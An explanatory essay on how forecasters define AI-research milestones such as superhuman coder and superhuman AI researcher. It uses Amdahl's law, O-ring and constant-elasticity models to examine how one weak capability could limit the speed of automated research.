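# How AI Research Milestones Are Defined: Bottleneck Capabilities and the Gaps Between Levels of Research Ability

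## The milestones and the work they describe

Forecasts of advanced AI often list milestones and give a probable date for each. A milestone is a defined level of capability, such as "can do all the coding at an AI company". Many current milestones concern AI research itself, because an AI that can do the work of AI researchers can help build its successors, which can then help more. This feedback loop may speed up progress a great deal. The size of the speedup depends on exactly what the AI can do at each stage.

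An older question was when "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, would arrive, meaning roughly AI that can do almost everything. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), illustrates the problem with that question. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The answers are 69 years apart, even though a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do their jobs. AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has largely given up the term, keeping it for loose references to a whole group of late milestones. In remarks to The Guardian, reported in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI argued that the term made sense when AI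 systems only played chess or Go, but means less now that existing systems are already fairly general.

Talk of "timelines" has the same problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post of November 2026, listed the events people may have in mind: the arrival of an AI with some particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the moment humans drop out of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover by AIs, or everyone's death. That same month Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz put the chance of this somewhat below one half. We can tell that the two forecasts are fairly close only because they concern the same milestone.

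Much of the vocabulary comes from AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and three other co-authors. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence about a year after automating coding. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the scenario's supplements, gives the reasoning behind that timing. The forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period between automated coding and AI far beyond human ability.

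### What AI research consists of

Most of the work of improving AI models consists of experiments. A researcher has an idea for changing the way a model learns, trains a model with the change, and checks whether it comes out better. In *When Decades Become Days*, an outsider's guide to AI 2027 from Second Thoughts, Steve Newman points out that researchers have plenty of ideas but can't tell beforehand which ones will work. They have to try them, and every trial takes engineering time and computing power.

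Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if its training examples came in a different order. She first has to decide that this is worth testing ahead of twenty other ideas, and design a test that could show her wrong. Then she writes the code and trains two small models on the company's chips, one with the old order and one with the new, while somebody watches for crashes. Finally, she judges whether the difference between the models is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes similar stages, from generating and ranking ideas to analysing the results, which in turn suggest new ideas. *EXP-Bench* (2025), a set of test tasks drawn from published AI papers, divides a single experiment into design, implementation, execution and conclusion.

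The supply of chips limits all of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch a typical month in which most of the company's computing power goes into one large training run and several teams share the rest. Each team trains one small model a week, with tiny runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that do well move to a larger scale, and the best eventually enter the large run. While one team writes code, another team's experiment uses the chips. Experiment compute, the computing power available for research experiments, therefore rarely sits idle, so a company whose teams all code twice as fast does not automatically get twice as many experiments.

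For forecasting purposes, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work into experiment selection, which covers having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, and experiment implementation, which covers writing the code, running it and monitoring the run. Skill at selection is called research taste. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland also counts setting an overall research direction as part of taste. By his definition, a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same experiment compute. *TasteVal* (2026) tests taste separately from coding by having the evaluated model only propose experiments and interpret their results, while the same fixed coding agent implements and runs every experiment.

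Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master implementation first. Code is plentiful as training material, and it is easier to judge whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running. But implementation includes debugging, distributing a job across many machines, and noticing when a run has gone wrong, and an AI could be good at one of these and bad at another. Newman complained in Second Thoughts, with some justification, that AI 2027 gave too little detail about the specific activities within AI research, and so about the full list of abilities an AI would need.

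### The AI 2027 ladder

The takeoff forecast assumes that AI masters the coding part of the job in March 2027. It then predicts what would follow if the company improved only its software and gained no more computing power for training. Mastering coding is the first milestone, and three higher ones follow it.

| Milestone | Short definition | Median human-only time to the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
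|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 4 years, unless the first SC is already an SAR (15% chance) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human: its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one | 95 years | 250 |
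| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | – | 2,000 |

For SC, SAR and SIAR, "faster" means working at 30 times the speed of the company's best person, and "many copies" means having 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. It compares two hypothetical copies of the leading company, with the same staff, chips and starting state of the art. Researchers at the first use their AIs to speed up the work, while those at the second may study AIs as experimental subjects but may not let them design or code anything. If the second company needs five weeks to make the progress that the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The shared starting point matters because easy discoveries run out. A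 multiplier of 250 means that unaided humans would need 250 times as long to make the same progress on the harder problems that remain by then, not that software improves 250 times faster than it did in 2025.

Human-only time measures the distance between two milestones. It is the number of years a company that has just reached one milestone, such as a superhuman coder, would need to reach the next if it stopped using that AI and had the same number of human researchers do the work by themselves on the same chips. Nobody expects a company to do this, so the 95 years in the table should be read only as a measure of how difficult the step is.

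Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier gives calendar time:

4 human-only years ÷ 5 = 0.8 calendar years

In the published forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland simulate the multiplier rising as the AI improves, from 5 at SC to 25 at SAR. With this rise and the 15% chance that there is no gap to cross, the median falls to 0.3 years. Gaps of 19 and 95 human-only years shrink to medians of 0.3 and 0.16 calendar years. These times are so short only because the multipliers grow along with the gaps. A company stuck at a multiplier of 5 would need almost four years to get from SAR to SIAR.

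Neither column of numbers is based on much measurement. The multipliers combine rough calculation with small surveys of researchers, and the human-only times come largely from the authors' own judgement. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was that it was hard to know how even to ask about them. For the last gap, the forecast's 80% interval runs from 2.4 to a million human-only years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the top of that range was probably too high.

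In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which accounts for growth in computing power and treats coding and research taste as separate inputs. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder (AC), which is less demanding than SC. It is reached when AIs alone are as productive at a company's coding as its human coders alone. The new model kept the names SAR, SIAR and ASI but revised their definitions. It put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the old model had, mainly because it predicted a smaller speed-up from AI along the way. By November 2026 the group again expected an SAR in 2027.

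### Uneven capability

AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others, but the short definitions compare an AI with a person as though each had a single level of skill. Newman noted in Second Thoughts that when AI 2027 came out, models had long outperformed the average radiologist at a range of image-analysis tasks but still could not do a radiologist's job.

The same thing happens inside AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives examples of AI systems doing better and worse than human experts. AI systems have found better solutions than experts to one AI safety research problem, and in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will work. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. These results don't quite fit the pattern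 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, since picking promising ideas is a matter of taste and debugging is part of implementation. This reversal shouldn't be given too much weight, though. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes an early experiment in which the AI only had to say which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, which is a good deal easier than coming up with an idea.

The phrase "superhuman at AI research" is ambiguous because an AI could be far better than any human researcher at one half of the job and far worse than most at the other. For example, it might write flawless experiment code in minutes but choose experiments only about as well as a first-year student. In AI 2027's terms, this AI might well be a superhuman coder. A company would gladly use it to write code while human scientists decided what to test, but wouldn't let it run the whole research programme.

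Kokotajlo and Lifland partly recognize this in their full definition of SC, where they note that such a system will have some research taste when it first appears, and may even be a complete SAR if coding is the last skill to arrive. This is why the table's first row has an odd entry. The distance from SC to SAR depends on the order in which AI acquires the skills, and people have been bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines.

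Unevenness also means that an AI that has only just become good enough to replace a person will not have the same skill profile as that person. It can replace them only when its weakest relevant skill is good enough, and by then its other skills have passed that level. Lifland told AXRP that by the time an AI can fully replace a human at coding, it is probably much better than humans at most of the tasks involved.

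How long the wait lasts is disputed. Newman reports Lifland's argument that large coding projects already require fuzzy judgement, such as deciding how to approach the work or noticing that one is on the wrong track. Lifland argues that an AI which learns this judgement from coding can apply it to less tidy jobs. If that is right, AI's remaining weaknesses should disappear fairly quickly once coding is solved. Newman worries that judgement may be hard to learn from coding, or may not transfer. In that case, an AI that could do everything in AI research would be harder to build, and even after it arrived, making AI equally strong in other fields could take a good deal more work.

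Anyone using one of these milestones therefore has to decide which skills the AI must pass the bar in. If coding is enough, the milestone may arrive well before an AI that can choose its own experiments. If the AI must match the best researcher in every skill, the date depends on whichever skill takes longest to reach that level, and success in other skills does little to bring it forward.

The upper milestones are based on differences between human researchers. An SIAR's lead over the best researcher is a multiple of that researcher's lead over the median colleague. If the best researcher at a company is ten times as valuable as the median one, an SIAR with twice that lead is ten times ten, or a hundred, times as valuable as the best. If the best is only 20% better than the median, the same calculation makes an SIAR only 44% better than the best, which seems too small a lead to call "superintelligent".

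## What an AI must be able to do to count as a superhuman researcher

The full definitions of superhuman coder (SC) and superhuman AI researcher (SAR) add conditions to the 30-fold speed and number. A company has a superhuman coder only if it can run all those agents on 5% of its computing power, leaving the rest for training and experiments. The agents' speed, 30 times that of the top coder, is an average across tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the time to a finished task, so an agent that writes code only a few times faster than a person could still qualify if it wasted less effort. The agents must also be 30 times as fast, on average, as other top coders with complementary skills, so they need more than one coder's specialities.

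An SAR must meet these conditions for the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments. The *Timelines Forecast*, AI 2027's supplement on when SC will arrive, words the conditions slightly differently, comparing the number of agents with the number of research engineers rather than researchers. In it, Lifland and a co-author expected the first SC to have at least the research taste of the median researcher at a leading company, but did not require it.

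The words "on average" leave it unclear how bad an AI may be at its worst task. Suppose the top coder needs one eight-hour day for each of 100 tasks. An AI does 99 of them in a minute each but takes five working days on the last. If we average the speedups for each task, the AI is about 475 times faster than the coder and passes easily. If we compare total time instead, the AI takes a little over five days rather than 100, which is only 19 times faster, and it fails. If the AI couldn't do the last task, the average speedup would barely change, but the job would never be finished.

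### The weakest capability

In computer engineering, Amdahl's law is that the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the speedup of the whole. In the LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025), Steve Newman argued that AI could multiply the pace of AI research by 25, 250 or 2,000 only if it sped up practically every detail of the work, and he expected some details to be hard to speed up. In the comments, he imagined a large number of very fast AIs that were poor at choosing experiments. They might be worth little, since the company would still have to wait for people to choose the experiments.

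Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Newman might well be right about AIs over the next few years, but that an AI with such a weakness wouldn't be an SAR. He proposed reading every AI 2027 milestone as a claim about the AI's weakest bottleneck capability. On this reading, an SC has to outdo all research engineers at all engineering tasks, including any that would otherwise hold up the rest. An SAR has to outdo all human researchers in the same way. An SIAR needs its much larger lead even in the skills that are hardest for AI.

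One of the forecasters found this slightly too strict. An SAR could be worse than people at some activities, the forecaster wrote, but not at many and not by much, because it still has to do the best researcher's job 30 times faster. Greenblatt answered that he had meant the same thing. He considered a weakness acceptable if it doesn't hold up the work, and his test was that adding human researchers to the AIs would bring negligible value. He also conceded that "all engineering tasks" might be too strong. The forecaster agreed that they differed only in wording.

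So an AI can be an SAR even if it draws ugly charts, but not if it can't tell a real improvement from a lucky run, because every experiment depends on that judgement.

Newman accepted the correction in a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025). He explained that he had taken "AI researcher" to cover only what people with that job title do, and had assumed that some of the work of improving models fell outside it. He no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit the speed of research once a company had reached each milestone, but thought he might instead have to raise his estimate of how long the milestones would take to reach.

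Suppose AI masters every AI research skill by 2028 except diagnosing failed training runs, which it masters in 2031. On Newman's original reading, an SAR exists in 2028, but failed runs keep research far below 25 times its normal speed for the next three years. On Greenblatt's reading, there is no SAR until 2031, and failed runs are no special obstacle after that. Under this second reading, a task that is hard to automate delays the milestone instead of limiting research speed afterward.

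### Does the definition settle the argument?

Both readings of that example have the same AIs arriving on the same dates and differ only in which one they call an SAR, so Greenblatt may have won the point by definition. During the exchange, Newman argued that if an SAR needs every skill that goes into producing better models, then the forecast's 80% interval for getting there from SC, 1.5 to 10 human-only years, is unreasonably short. If it needs only a narrower set, he argued, then the multipliers are too high. Greenblatt replied that the definition was the broad one and that Newman's main disagreement was probably with the human-only time. Newman largely agreed. In the follow-up he added that if an SAR is close to superhuman at everything, then people will have to reach that level without an SAR to help them.

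Greenblatt also doubted these numbers, but in the opposite direction. He thought AI 2027's human-only times were somewhat too long and its multipliers too high, and on balance he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the forecast. He and Newman agreed on what an SAR was but still disagreed about how far away it was.

A weakness in AI research ability can delay ASI much longer if it persists after the SAR milestone than if it must be fixed to reach SAR. If fixing it adds ten human-only years to the step from SC to SAR, that step takes two more calendar years at an SC's multiplier of 5. But if the weakness remains after the company has its SAR and holds the multiplier at 10, the 114 human-only years from SAR to ASI would take more than eleven calendar years, compared with less than one in the published forecast. The forecast counts hard tasks as part of the step to SAR, so they add a couple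 of years to it instead of a possible decade.

The two-year figure assumes, however, that superhuman coders speed up fixing the weakness as much as they speed up everything else. This is doubtful, since the weakness is by definition something the AI does badly. Newman's example was business strategy. If AIs are bad at evaluating business plans, it may be hard to train better AIs without people to do the evaluating. If most of the work needs human judgement, ten human-only years could take nearly ten calendar years. The takeoff forecast gives a 30% chance that the step from SC to SAR is a scientific problem and not just an engineering one, but even then the simulation divides the human-only time by the same general multiplier.

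Greenblatt conceded that Amdahl's law applies to the speedup from superhuman coders, though he wasn't sure it would change the final result much. He also thought that a shortage of computing power could be a very important limit even with perfect AI researchers, and that anyone who doubted the largest multipliers should argue from that shortage rather than from tasks that are hard to automate. Greenblatt's reading answers Newman's original objection to the later multipliers, but it also makes the forecast depend more heavily on the four human-only years between SC and SAR.

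### What counts as AI research

Applying Greenblatt's reading requires knowing which tasks AI research includes. Newman found that AI 2027 left out activities that were mostly outside the experiments themselves: collecting and cleaning data, designing tests for new models, managing training runs, checking safety, and "vibe checks", in which people try a model out to see whether it seems right. He expected the list to grow because each field in which a company wants its model to do well, such as law or health care, might need its own way of generating data and judging answers, probably with help from experts.

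roottwo, a software engineer who joined the discussion, attempted a full list and came up with six kinds of activity:

- core algorithmic research, meaning the choice of questions and the design, running and interpretation of experiments
- machine-learning engineering, such as building and maintaining the system that trains a model across many machines
- acquiring and curating data, including hiring people to produce or check it
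- safety research and evaluation
- turning models into products, which covers design, legal compliance and marketing
- physical infrastructure, from buying chips to securing electricity

roottwo thought even a narrow definition of a superhuman researcher and coder would cover the research and the engineering. Safety evaluation and products could be left out if the question was how fast a company could improve its models internally. roottwo was unsure about physical infrastructure. AI 2027's takeoff forecast mostly avoids that problem by assuming no growth in training compute, although somebody still has to keep the existing chips running. Leaving out safety evaluation is harder to justify. If a company won't let a new model work on its successor until people have tested it, the testing takes up calendar time like any other step.

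Data is the most contentious item. Lifland told Newman that the forecast was supposed to cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AIs better at AI research. He was inclined to exclude work done by anyone else, and the main example he could think of was data collection. The progress multiplier also excludes the benefit of using new models to generate training data, though Lifland was not sure it should. He said he hadn't put much effort into drawing the boundary. He thought it mattered less than Newman did, because he expected automation to be less uneven and because research taste, which he considered the key skill, carries over fairly well between fields. He agreed that field-specific expertise also helps.

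Greenblatt's list of necessary skills was much longer. He thought an SAR had to be better than humans at basically everything except vision. He then softened this, saying that because AI improves unevenly, an SAR would probably need to be competitive with the best human experts at basically everything except vision, and better than them at the central work of AI research. He expected it to arrive at about the same time as an AI that could do any remote job that doesn't require eyesight. Newman was startled and wrote that he would never have guessed this from the name. He asked the forecasters to state near the top of their documents which activities were in and out of scope.

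He also asked why vision should be the exception. If an SAR must be a superb writer to improve future models' creative writing, he argued, then surely it must see superbly to improve their vision. Greenblatt replied that human researchers don't need to be great novelists to build a model that writes better fiction, and that there were plenty of ways to improve a model's vision without an AI that sees better than people. He gave a different reason for the long list, which was that an SAR would probably have to match people at most basic mental abilities, including learning from few examples, and could then pick up nearly anything else quickly. He thought that expertise outside machine learning and software, if it couldn't be learned quickly on the job, was basically never important for building more capable AI, except perhaps for getting data from people. Lifland made a similar argument, and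 acknowledged that the forecast's supplement didn't justify it thoroughly because its authors hadn't got round to it.

I would put the crux at how the first SAR comes by its skills, if the sources' two positions are to have one.

If an AI learns new fields as quickly as a good new employee, the boundary of AI research hardly matters, since the AI can fill its own gaps. If its skills come mostly from heavy training on particular kinds of task, it may fail at any activity missing from the list. There is some support for both views in how human companies work. Researchers with no medical training build models that give medical advice, but they hire doctors to check the answers.

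### Tests that take the people away

One way to look for the weakest capability without listing every activity is to imagine the company without its people and ask whether the work would continue. AI Futures Project used this idea in its definitions of December 2025. To count as an automated coder (AC), an AI must match human coders of that date working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

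An SAR must be an AC with excellent research taste. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's research staff would if everyone were as skilled as the best person there. This share is smaller than the one for coding because companies currently devote less human labour to ideas than to code. The definition sets a higher standard for taste than for coding, where the AI only has to match the company's actual staff.

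Without the budgets, AIs could count as superhuman researchers even if running them took half of a company's chips and left too few for their experiments.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC more plainly, as arriving when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second-quarter update kept almost the same wording. This version is easier to grasp, but it isn't quite the same test, because a company's preference depends on wages and running costs as well as speed. It also depends on how well the engineers can work without AI by then. Engineers who have relied on AI for years, and who maintain code that no human has ever read, may be slower without it than engineers were in 2025. The company might then choose the AI partly because its staff were out of practice. The December definition avoids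 this problem by comparing the AI with coders of 2025.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, applies the same idea to whole sectors of the economy. Her example of a sector that is nowhere near automation is farming. Without tractors and other machines, she expects that harvests would fall by well over 90%. Without people they would fall by 100%, because the machines would just sit there. These two losses don't have to add up to 100%, since people and machines each make the other more useful. Cotra uses them to define three thresholds:

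- **Adequacy:** the sector can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AIs would slow the sector down more than losing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** the sector would do better without people, as in chess, where a human partner no longer adds anything to a computer.

AC is close to parity for coding alone. Cotra points out that at parity, people will probably still be better than AI at many important subtasks, so losing them would still hurt. Her definition of "full automation of AI R&D" is somewhat stricter than parity. It requires that if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure pretty arbitrary, and warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time. Greenblatt's condition,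 that adding people brings negligible value, is stricter still and falls just short of supremacy.

The farming example also answers half of a question that a reader raised under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on LessWrong, which was whether AI could make development 10 or 100 times faster before a company was able to lay off its engineers. The example shows that it could. If AI makes coding ten times faster but lacks an essential skill that the engineers have, removing the AI would cut the pace by 90%, while removing the engineers would stop coding completely. The company would therefore keep its engineers despite the very large speedup.

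The same reader asked how anyone would know that AC had arrived. This is a serious problem, because no company is likely to dismiss its engineers just to find out. Cotra likewise says of adequacy that nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that might barely manage it. When she wrote, she thought AI agents left to themselves would probably get stuck and bring progress to a halt within weeks, though tens of thousands of them, writing a lot of terrible code, might push research forward a little over several years. Even a real trial could mislead if it was too short, and neither her definition nor AI Futures Project's specifies how long the people should stay away.

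Newman suggested tracking the share of all AI research tasks that AI speeds up by a factor of 1.1, 1.5 or 2, which is easier to observe. If a steadily growing range of tasks gets at least a modest speedup, weak capabilities are probably not limiting progress. If the large speedups stay within a fixed group of tasks, or people have to supervise as much as before, weak capabilities probably are limiting it. This measure doesn't require laying anyone off, but unlike the removal tests, it requires a list of research activities. And as farming shows, a large speedup on a task doesn't mean that AI could do the task alone.

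### One invented AI and ten tests

Suppose a company has an AI that finishes coding tasks in a tenth of the time the company's top coder needs. The company can run 30 copies of it per researcher on 5% of its computing power. With another 1%, the AI can choose and interpret experiments as well as the best researcher. But it can't tell good specialist training data from bad, so doctors, lawyers and other experts on the technical staff have to check the data to keep errors out of the experiments. The company makes 100 units of progress a month with people and AIs working together. It would make 15 with people alone and 60 with AIs alone.

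| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SC, April 2025 | Fails | It works at 10 times the top coder's speed, not 30 |
| SAR, April 2025 | Fails | It is too slow, and its weakness with data may count against it too |
| Greenblatt's condition | Fails | The experts still add a great deal |
| AC, December 2025 | Passes | AI coders alone outproduce the human coders |
| SAR, December 2025 | Passes | It is an AC with the taste of the best researcher |
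| Company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI coding | Passes | The AI can do their work without them, and faster |
| Adequacy | Passes | AIs alone still make progress |
| Parity | Passes | Losing the AIs costs 85%, losing the people 40% |
| Cotra's full automation | Fails | Losing the people costs more than 25% |
| Supremacy | Fails | The company is better off with people |

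The invented AI qualifies as an SAR even though the company would lose 40% of its progress without its people, which is the most awkward result. AI Futures Project summarizes the milestone as an AI that can fully automate AI research and make all human researchers obsolete, but the detailed definition checks only coding and research taste. The definition can therefore miss a bottleneck capability that is neither. Lifland was aware of a related gap in the model, which assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast a bit.

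Cotra's 25% test can detect the weakness, but only if the company employs the doctors and lawyers itself. If they are outside contractors, they would stay when the technical staff were fired, progress might drop by only 10%, and the same AI would count as full automation.

### Without the 30-times requirement

The speed requirement alone keeps the invented AI in the table from qualifying as an SC. Greenblatt multiplied the 30-fold speed of the original SAR by its 30-fold number and got 900 times as much labour. AI Futures Project dropped the speed and number requirements in December, so an SAR now only has to match the company's best researchers at their usual speed and number. When the group compared its new forecast with the old one, it went back to SC so that both dates would refer to the same milestone. Comparing SAR dates from before and after the change needs similar care, because the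 requirement became much weaker but the name stayed the same.

The change also weakens Greenblatt and Newman's conclusion. Greenblatt argued in part that even where an SAR was only as good as a person, it would finish 30 times sooner. Under the December definition, an AI that equals people at a task need not be any faster than they are. Its coding may be far ahead of people's by the time its taste matches theirs, and the AI Futures Model calculates the resulting speed separately. But a company could now have an SAR and need none of its human researchers, while one task still took as long as before and held up all the others.

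## How one weak capability limits the speed of research

A slow task slows a company down more when it makes up a larger share of the work. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI does 99 days' worth of the work 1,000 times faster but can't help with the remaining day's worth. The project then takes about 1.1 days, which is about 91 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would finish only a couple of hours sooner, and the speedup would be 100 times.

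Amdahl's law states this in general form. If s is the share of the original time that AI doesn't shorten, and AI does everything else k times faster, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

The speedup stays below 1 ÷ s, however large k becomes. Research can reach AI 2027's multiplier of 25 only if the work that AI doesn't speed up is at most 4% of the original total. For the multiplier of 2,000, the limit is 0.05%, or about one hour in a working year.

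Newman gave his own example in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. In it, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. An AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is no real help with the remaining ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

One reader wondered whether the law might work in AI's favour. In the reader's example, 199 activities take people a year each and one takes a century. If the activities run in parallel, an AI that was half as good as people at some of the 199 but 100 times better at the slow one would finish in two years. Newman didn't believe that any single task holds up human research so badly, and asked which activity the slow one was meant to be.

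Greenblatt accepted most of Newman's example but thought it left out the AI's speed. An SAR, as AI 2027 defined it, works 30 times faster than people, including at the ten awkward activities. The last 1% of the work then takes a thirtieth of the time, and the cap rises from 100 to 3,000. This holds even if the AI is no more skilled than a person at those activities and extra copies are useless for them. Greenblatt added that by the time the multiplier reaches 1,000, AI 2027's AIs are running at about 100 times human speed, which would put the cap at 10,000.

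Under the December definition, which dropped the 30-fold speed, the cap could stay at 100.

### When speed and numbers don't help

Newman answered that speed and numbers may not make up for poor quality. He expected that for some time AIs would produce unusable work in some activities, and a faster AI would only produce more of it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly criticizes the standard economic model of research for treating one good researcher as equivalent to some number of bad ones. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

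As an exception, Newman allowed that many poor attempts can replace one good one if the company can easily recognize the best. Suppose an AI succeeds in fixing a bug one time in 100, and an automatic test can check each attempt in a second. A thousand copies will almost certainly fix the bug. But if the AI picks a good research direction one time in 100, and checking each direction takes a month on the company's chips, a thousand copies are little help.

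This objection applies only before an SAR exists, when a company may still need people for the ten activities and Newman's cap of 100 holds. The 2025 definition of an SAR rules out weaknesses that severe.

Greenblatt used pure mathematics to show how much of the objection still applies once an SAR exists. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times normal speed, he expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematics also involves many different activities, but the best mathematicians can do them all or learn to. AI research differs mainly in that it needs chips for experiments.

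Until research is fully automated, it also matters where a weak skill falls in the sequence of steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how firms automate, finds that companies gain more when AI can do several steps in a row, because each hand-off between AI and a person has a cost. Suppose an AI can write an experiment's code and analyse the results but can't debug a failed run. A person then has to step in halfway, work out what the AI has done, fix the run and hand it back. Small improvements in the AI's debugging bring no gain until it can debug unsupervised, which removes both hand-offs at once.

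### Times that add and qualities that multiply

Amdahl's law assumes that a company does the same tasks, only faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland objected that an AI could also choose better tasks. They imagined an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but worse than people at running them, in a company whose researchers spend half their time running experiments. By Amdahl's law, this AI could at most double the speed of research. But if each experiment it chose was worth five of the old ones, research would go five times faster even if no task took less time. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that choosing experiments N times better multiplies the speed of research by N, regardless of the rest of the process.

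Newman thought this worked only if progress were the product of two factors, and he thought AI research had far more. He also expected AI to be able to implement experiments long before it could choose them well. Lifland replied that the passage was meant to answer a cruder objection than Newman's. He still thought research taste acts as a multiplier and doesn't divide into many separate skills, and he asked Newman for examples of such skills that don't improve together.

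I find Kokotajlo and Lifland right about taste but wrong about "regardless".

If a bug ruins an experiment's result, the experiment has no value, even if it would otherwise have been worth five ordinary ones. If bugs ruin half of such experiments, the average gain falls from 5 times to 2.5 times.

A standard economic model for this kind of failure is the O-ring theory, which Michael Kremer introduced in 1993. It is named after the defective gasket involved in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger (*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, 2025). In the theory, a product's expected value depends on the qualities of all its steps multiplied together. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the team gets nine of them right 99% of the time but the tenth only 20% of the time. The project then succeeds 18% of the time. Making the nine good steps perfect raises this to 20%, while bringing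 the tenth up to 99% raises it to 90%.

Because these capabilities multiply, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Research taste might improve tenfold, which would offset a good deal of weakness elsewhere. But the chance of getting the code right can't rise above 100%, so improving nearly flawless code speeds up research only a little, while terrible code can slow it almost to a halt.

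Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply similar reasoning to the algorithms themselves. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process comes to need a hundredth of the computing power it used before, the total falls from 100 to 50.5. Efficiency almost doubles, but further improvements to the same process add very little. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that progress will therefore come in spurts that stall. A company could easily mistake such a spurt for the start of a lasting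 acceleration.

### Between adding and multiplying

Economists use a single formula to cover both cases. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the computing power for research, L is the amount of thinking that people and AIs put in, and Y is the speed of progress. If all three are measured as multiples of their present levels, each equals 1 today. The weight a measures how much K matters now compared with L. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily K and L can replace each other. Economists call this the constant-elasticity function because ρ stays the same as K and L change.

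At an exponent of −1, the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (a ÷ K + (1 − a) ÷ L). This is Amdahl's law again, with each part's share of the original time divided by that part's speedup. As the exponent approaches zero, the formula approaches K^a × L^(1 − a), in which the inputs multiply. At values in between, a shortage of one input lowers output, but more of the other partly makes up for it.

With any exponent below zero, progress has a ceiling. If L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term with L shrinks to nothing and leaves

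ceiling = a^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, a is one half, so the ceiling is (1/2)^(−1) = 2 at an exponent of −1 and (1/2)^(−5) = 32 at an exponent of −0.2. The table also shows the speed with 900 times as much labour, the amount Greenblatt calculated for the original SAR.

| Exponent | Speed with 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
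| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | None |

The ceilings differ greatly, but a company with its first SAR would be well below the higher ones. For that company, changing the exponent from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024 but the speed only from 10 to 17. The exact exponent matters much more once AI labour has grown by a factor of 100,000 or more.

### The economics of weak links

The same mathematics appears in research on whether AI could make the whole economy grow explosively. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes a 2017 study of this question by Aghion, Jones and Jones: AI that replaced people in producing ideas could in principle lead to unlimited growth, but the sectors of the economy that are hard to improve limit its growth. Charles Jones later made a similar argument about the steps of research itself. Economists call the mechanism Baumol's cost disease. As automated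 tasks become cheap, the remaining tasks account for a growing share of the cost and eventually determine the overall speed.

How strict this limit is depends on whether a company can do less of the slow tasks. Tadepalli's model, which applies the idea to AI research, has a simple formula for it. If people must still do a share h of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, then

ceiling = (1 ÷ h)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

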